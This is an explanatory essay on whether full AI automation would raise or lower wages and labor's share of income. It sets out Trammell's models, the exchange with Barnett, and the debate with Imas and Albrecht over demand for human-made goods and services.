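Land, minerals and energy are the main reasons to expect decreasing returns. Trammell thinks constant returns are a reasonable approximation for an economy not too different from today's, because natural resources earn a small share of income. His example of √(AK + BL) is extreme because it corresponds to a fixed resource that earns half of all income. If the resource earned 5%, the same hundredfold increase in capital would lower the wage by about a fifth instead of 90%.

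Trammell and Korinek work out how much complementarity it takes to overcome the crowding. They assume that land earns a constant share of income and that all technological progress improves capital. Wages then rise only if ρ is smaller than the share of income that doesn't go to land. If land earns 5% of income, ρ has to be below 0.95, which means an elasticity of substitution below 20. So wages would still rise unless machines were nearly perfect substitutes for people.

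The upper limit on the elasticity is one divided by land's share of income, so it would be 10 if land earned 10% and 2 if land earned half. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of slow automation, wages peak after about ten years when a fixed resource earns 10% of income, but keep rising without the fixed resource.

Factories and roads can act like land for a while if AI grows faster than people can build them. If they earned a third of income and couldn't expand, the limit on the elasticity would be only 3. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives a limit of the same form, 1/α, and finds that existing estimates lie below it. In that model, AI raises wages and lowers labor's share whenever the elasticity is between 1 and 1/α.

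### The exchange with Matthew Barnett

Two weeks before Trammell's post, Epoch AI published a much more pessimistic article by Matthew Barnett, *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Barnett (2025) put the chance that wages fall too low to live on at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

His argument rests on decreasing returns. He expects AI to speed up innovation, which could raise wages for many years. But innovation can't continue forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, more AI workers would compete for the same land and energy, and wages would fall toward the cost of keeping a worker running, which for an AI could be less than the cost of feeding a person.

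Barnett also rejects the reply that comparative advantage would protect people. Comparative advantage implies that people and machines can both gain from trade, but a person's gain might still be too small to buy enough food.

On 7 February 2025, Barnett commented under Trammell's post that he and Trammell had identified almost exactly the same conditions for falling wages. Trammell agreed, but added that the different uses of capital mattered too. When another reader asked why their conclusions seemed so different, Barnett said that he found the conditions fairly plausible, and that Trammell either found them less likely or had suspended judgment. Trammell answered that he was "just not taking a stand here", but that he might be more pessimistic than Barnett about wages on balance, because moving capital away from workers could lower wages even without decreasing returns.

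The two arguments also apply over different timescales. Barnett's long-run argument depends on innovation slowing down, while Trammell's depends on robots improving quickly, so wages could fall in the way Trammell describes long before natural resources ran short.

### Where people's income would come from

Barnett's forecast is about wages, and he doesn't expect people to starve. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that full automation would make most people much better off even as wages collapsed, because people also have other sources of income.

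Those other sources depend on who owns capital and what governments do. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) warn that a much larger capital share would tend to increase inequality greatly even if many well-paid jobs remained. In their December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing unless governments tax capital heavily.

Trammell expects plenty of income to redistribute. He told Patel in June 2026 that if AI could automate enough jobs to create a new kind of political problem, output would probably be growing very fast too. The exception would be if the machines cost only slightly less than the workers they replaced, because many people could then lose their jobs without output growing much.

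Trammell had been more hopeful about inequality in February 2025, when a reader of his post worried that a high capital share would concentrate political power. He suggested that full automation might lead to enough redistribution to shrink income inequality, because high taxes can discourage productive people from working but don't discourage robots. He guessed that even if wages stayed high or rose, most people's income would eventually come from redistribution or from returns on their investments, including investments that started small.

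## Whether a taste for human work could keep labor scarce and valuable

Customers may want a person to do some jobs even when a machine could do them just as well. For example, a concert by human musicians is a different product from a robot's perfect imitation. Trammell uses the term "human-intrinsic goods" for products that people value partly because a human provides them. If people spend enough on these goods, labor could keep a large share of income even after machines can do everything people can.

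In December 2025, Trammell and Patel assumed that full automation is coming. In a note of 8 January 2026, they cited a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose answers imply a median date just after 2100 for machines that can do all human work. They also responded to the objection that some jobs, such as giving athletic or artistic performances, are intrinsically human. They wrote that their conclusions hold even if machines can't do every job, as long as each job has a machine-made alternative that buyers regard as a fairly good substitute, so that spending doesn't move rapidly to the human version as the machine version becomes plentiful. In a note added the next day, they included close substitutes in the definition of full automation, along with the condition that capital is abundant.

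The weaker definition allows for human concerts, but using it means assuming much of what objectors dispute. A survey about what machines will be able to do can't show whether buyers will accept the machine's version. Trammell addressed that question in his March 2026 essay.

### The case that people will keep paying for people

Less than three weeks after Trammell's essay appeared, Imas (2026) argued in *What will be scarce?* that automation will move workers into what he calls the relational sector, where a human's involvement is part of what the customer is buying. Imas extends this sector well beyond artists to teaching, care, therapy and hospitality, and says such categories employ nearly 50 million Americans. He points to Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store.

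His main evidence is how spending changes as people get richer. About 40% of American workers were on farms in 1900 and less than 2% are now, because people can only eat so much and spend the rest of their money on other things. The economists Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri estimate that rising incomes account for more than 75% of such shifts between sectors, and price changes for about a quarter. Richer households also spend a larger share of their money on restaurants, entertainment and education.

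In May, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) made a related argument in *You are not a horse*. Horses had essentially one job, so they had no other work once tractors could do it. But when automation makes a product cheaper, customers spend what they save on something else, and demand for human labor disappears only if none of that money reaches a worker anywhere in a supply chain. So far, much of the savings has gone to services, which now receive about two thirds of American consumer spending and pay a larger share of their income to workers than goods-producing industries do.

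This history shows that spending has moved toward work done by people, but not why. Until now, machines couldn't teach a class or look after a patient, so customers had to pay a person whether or not they cared who did the work. It is much less clear whether they would still choose a person if a machine could do the work too.

Imas's experiments come closer to answering that. He and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints and varied what they told bidders about AI's part in making the prints. Making a print exclusive raised its value by 44% if a human had made it and by 21% if AI had. In an earlier experiment with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay about twice as much for a product when they learned that a random group of others couldn't have it. These results are good evidence that buyers can care who made something and who else owns it. But they measure premiums on single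 objects, not the fraction of their income people would spend on human work. Imas told Patel in June that economists still lack data on what people would pay to keep a human involved in each kind of service.

### A simple economy in which labor's share rises

Trammell begins his essay with the best argument against his own conclusion. Suppose people consume goods made by capital (K) and human work (L), and their satisfaction, or utility, is

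u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Nobody in this economy needs human work. Machines alone can provide up to 10 units of utility, and people can add at most one. But prices depend on marginal utility, the extra satisfaction from one more unit, which is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human work. If L stays at 1 while K grows, the results are:

| Machine-made goods (K) | Their price relative to human work | Labor's share of spending |
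|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 99% |

When K is above 1, each doubling of the quantity of machine-made goods cuts their price by more than half, so total spending on them falls relative to spending on human work. The same eventually happens whenever the utility that machine-made goods can provide has an upper limit.

Human work is also a luxury in this economy. When K is 5, someone with 38% of the average budget spends nothing on it, the average person spends about half of their budget on it, and a very rich person spends about five sixths. Labor's share can therefore rise even if technology increases machine-made goods and human work in the same proportion.

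Trammell thinks standard growth models underrate the possibility that a taste for human work could keep labor scarce and valuable. They treat output as a single substance that people can consume or turn into new machines, which fixes the price of machines relative to consumer goods. Labor can then stay valuable only if it limits the production of both. But machines might build other machines without human help and become very plentiful, while consumers still compete for a fixed amount of human work. The models also usually assume that rich and poor people divide their budgets the same way, which rules out luxuries.

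### What else could absorb the income

Labor gains in the example because it is the only thing that stays scarce. Trammell replies that beaches, minerals, historical artifacts, cleared flight paths, patented products and inventions too new for mass production would stay scarce too. Mining makes up 1.2% of US GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6%. Labor would have to compete with these other scarce things for people's spending, but that doesn't explain why it would lose out, since human work and beaches can both keep a positive share of income if both stay scarce.

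Other spending goes toward beating rivals, as in war, lawsuits, marketing and cybersecurity. If all that matters is how much each side has compared with the others, doubling everyone's supply halves the price, and the contest takes a constant share of income. That would keep labor's share below 100% but above zero. Labor's share would fall to zero only if the value of extra spending fell more slowly than that as the totals grew. Trammell suggests that this could happen in a war where the larger force almost always wins once the forces are big enough. But he also suggests that lawyers might stop affecting verdicts once both sides have spent enough, in which case the share of income spent on them would fall.

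His argument about people who never have enough capital is stronger. A total utilitarian, who wants the sum of happiness in the universe to be as large as possible, might use capital to create happy artificial minds. If each unit of capital used this way is worth α to her, an additional unit is always worth at least α to her, however much she already has. If everyone in the economy above felt this way and α were 0.1, labor's share of spending would be about 27% instead of 99% at K = 10, and less than 4% at K = 100.

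Few people want capital for its own sake, but Trammell argues that in principle one such person could largely determine capital's share. She would save more than people who would rather buy concert tickets, so she would eventually own most of the wealth, and capital's share would depend mostly on her spending. Rich people who compete over who owns the most would have the same effect. Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta stock. Imas answered that if people had enough capital, its returns would fall and the rich would consume more. That is a good answer for people who save to consume later, but not for someone who wants the capital itself.

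The argument holds only if large fortunes last. Trammell and Patel discuss progressive taxes on capital and minimum spending rules that would stop the biggest savers' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's. Under such policies, ordinary consumers' tastes would continue to matter.

### The cost of an hour with a person

Human services take time, and Trammell expects that time to become more valuable as machines offer better ways to spend it. He changes the utility function to

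u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

where L is now the fraction of their time that people spend on human-intrinsic goods, and N is the quality of what machines provide. Nobody wants any human services once N(1 − e^(−K)) exceeds 1. If N is 2, this happens when K passes about 0.7. In the earlier example labor's fixed supply made it valuable, but here people wouldn't take it for free.

Trammell compares this to rich people who prefer a driverless Waymo and wouldn't take an Uber even if it were free. Appetite, stamina and space at home are limited, as time is, so a meal cooked by a person takes the place of one that a machine might cook better. People could get around these limits by having a human do some trivial step in an automated process, but he doubts that many buyers would value a machine-made sweater more because a person had sewn one stitch.

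If this argument is right, human work could become worthless, not just a small part of spending. But it works only if an hour with the machines' products is better than an hour with a person, which is the point in dispute. An Uber passenger mainly wants to get somewhere, but one reader of the essay objected that for many services the human is essential, so a robot's version would be a different service. The formula also treats time with people and time with machines' products as alternatives, although a concert uses both musicians and amplifiers. Trammell accepts that better equipment makes human performances more enjoyable, but expects it to improve robots' performances at least as much.

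### Machines that invent new things to buy

Labor's share rises in the first example because people eventually have enough of everything machines make. Trammell thinks machines will keep inventing new things for people to want. He replaces the fixed limit of 10 with N, which now stands for the range of goods and rises with each invention:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

With labor (L) at 1 and the number of goods (N) at 10, raising capital (K) from 10 to 100 raises labor's share of spending from 9% to 99%. If inventions raise N to 100 at the same time, labor's share falls to 1%. If they raise N only to 20, it rises to 35%. Labor's share therefore depends on how quickly new goods appear compared with how quickly capital accumulates.

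Trammell's best evidence comes from Joachim Hubmer's 2023 study of the US labor share, which models 362 goods. Hubmer finds that capital goods have become cheaper relative to consumer goods, and that richer people spend a larger fraction of their budgets on goods with labor-intensive supply chains. Both should have helped workers, but labor's share fell anyway, which Hubmer attributes to technology. Trammell thinks new products that use more capital have been replacing older ones within each of the 362 categories. However, Hubmer's list of goods is fixed, so the study doesn't measure new products directly. The fall may also result from the accounting changes that Imas mentioned.

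Much of the rest of Trammell's argument relies on analogy. He thinks being human will protect workers about as well as Coca-Cola's famous brand and ability to limit supply protected its original drink. Original Coca-Cola's share of US soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today, because most of the growth in soda came from new varieties, which enough drinkers accepted as substitutes.

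The comparison shows that a scarce and popular product can lose share as its rivals multiply, but not that people will accept a machine in place of a person as readily as they accept one soft drink in place of another. Trammell grants that even an enormous effort might never produce entertainment that people prefer to watching Lionel Messi or Magnus Carlsen. People can also invent new human services, though he argues that human abilities limit these much more than they limit what machines could offer.

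He also imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 reasoning that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend nearly all their income on singers. This didn't happen, largely because people invented goods like cars and smartphones that no number of horses could replace. That is evidence that new goods can keep performers from taking over the economy. But workers helped make the cars and smartphones, so labor as a whole kept a large share of income. To extend the argument from singers to labor in general, Trammell has to assume that machines will make the next new goods without people.

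Trammell repeated the argument in a comment under Imas's essay. Imas had written that today's billionaires spend a great deal on handmade goods and other people's attention, and that this suggests what everyone else will want as they get richer. Trammell answered that we could learn little about how an American with $40,000 spends it in 2026 from the habits of a rich person in medieval England. Imas replied that today's rich, unlike medieval ones, already have many automated goods to choose from, and that performers are too narrow a group to represent human services. Trammell conceded that if people buy medicine or coffee partly for the human contact, the share of income they spend on such goods may have risen a lot and could keep rising. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much of what people pay a nurse or a barista is for the contact, which nobody has measured well.

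In June 2026 Trammell told Patel that his "central prediction" was still that new goods would keep the share spent on human-intrinsic work negligible, "though it could go either way."

### How close to zero labor's share would fall

Trammell concludes that a taste for human work will probably slow the fall in labor's share but not reverse it. In two outcomes he allows for, the share stays above zero but inequality and political power look much the same as if it had fallen to zero. The share could settle at a low level, such as below 5%, or a few top entertainers could earn enough to keep it up while everyone else's wages kept shrinking as a fraction of GDP. A reader objected that the people still in demand would include teachers, coaches and physical therapists, who are far more numerous than star entertainers.

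Albrecht's calculation gives a figure below Trammell's 5%. He supposes that AI takes over all but 15% of the economy. The remaining spending goes to things like elder care and live performance, and at least 30% of it pays for human labor. Labor's share is then at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%. He calls this the lowest possible bound, but both numbers are assumptions, and lower ones would give a lower bound. Higher ones would matter for Trammell's conclusion. If 40% of spending went to services and half of that paid for labor, labor's share would be 20%.

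In January, Albrecht (2026) called a labor share of zero a knife-edge case in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*. He found it plausible that capital's share could rise to 60 or 70%. But unless machines are perfect substitutes for people, he argued, that share can approach 100% only if capital's return after depreciation always stays above what savers require, however much capital there is. Fast progress makes this condition harder to meet because it makes old machines obsolete sooner.

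The condition matters, but it is less special than the term "knife-edge" implies. In the CES function with an elasticity above one, capital's return never falls below A, and any A high enough to cover depreciation and satisfy savers meets the condition. Machines that could quickly build copies of themselves would have a high A.

### How new goods could slow measured growth

In February 2025, Trammell made the separate point that new goods could also hold back GDP growth in a fully automated economy. This depends on how statisticians measure growth. They average the growth rates of different goods, weighting each by its share of spending.

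His example has two goods. Each doubling of good 1 halves the value of another unit of it, while another unit of good 2 is always worth the same. At first only good 1 exists, and its output grows by 2% a year. Then a new technology automates all production and makes good 2 possible. For 14 years productivity in both goods grows by 30% a year, and people put all the extra capacity into good 2, until they spend 66 times as much on it as on good 1. After that, output of good 1 doubles every year, but productivity in good 2 stops growing. Since only 1/67 of spending goes to good 1, GDP grows by 100%/67, or about 1.5% a year. People are much better off with good 2, but without it GDP would be growing by 100% a year.

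In the usual Baumol argument, goods that only people can make hold back growth, but here machines make everything. Jess Riedel, commenting on the post, objected that the result comes from the assumed preferences and has little to do with automation or with good 2 being new. He said a slowly improving good that had always been available would have the same effect. Trammell agreed that the mechanism is basically Baumol's, but argued that the advances that make full automation possible are also likely to bring new goods that people would never otherwise have produced, so full automation and new goods could easily arrive together.

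If new goods keep arriving and each one improves slowly at first, output of every good can eventually grow fast while GDP never does. Trammell's January 2026 caveat that new goods might slow capital-driven growth relies on this process, though he said in the original post that it wasn't a very strong reason to expect slow growth. If new goods did have this effect, GDP could grow slowly while labor's share fell toward zero, so slow growth alone wouldn't show that the economy still needed workers.
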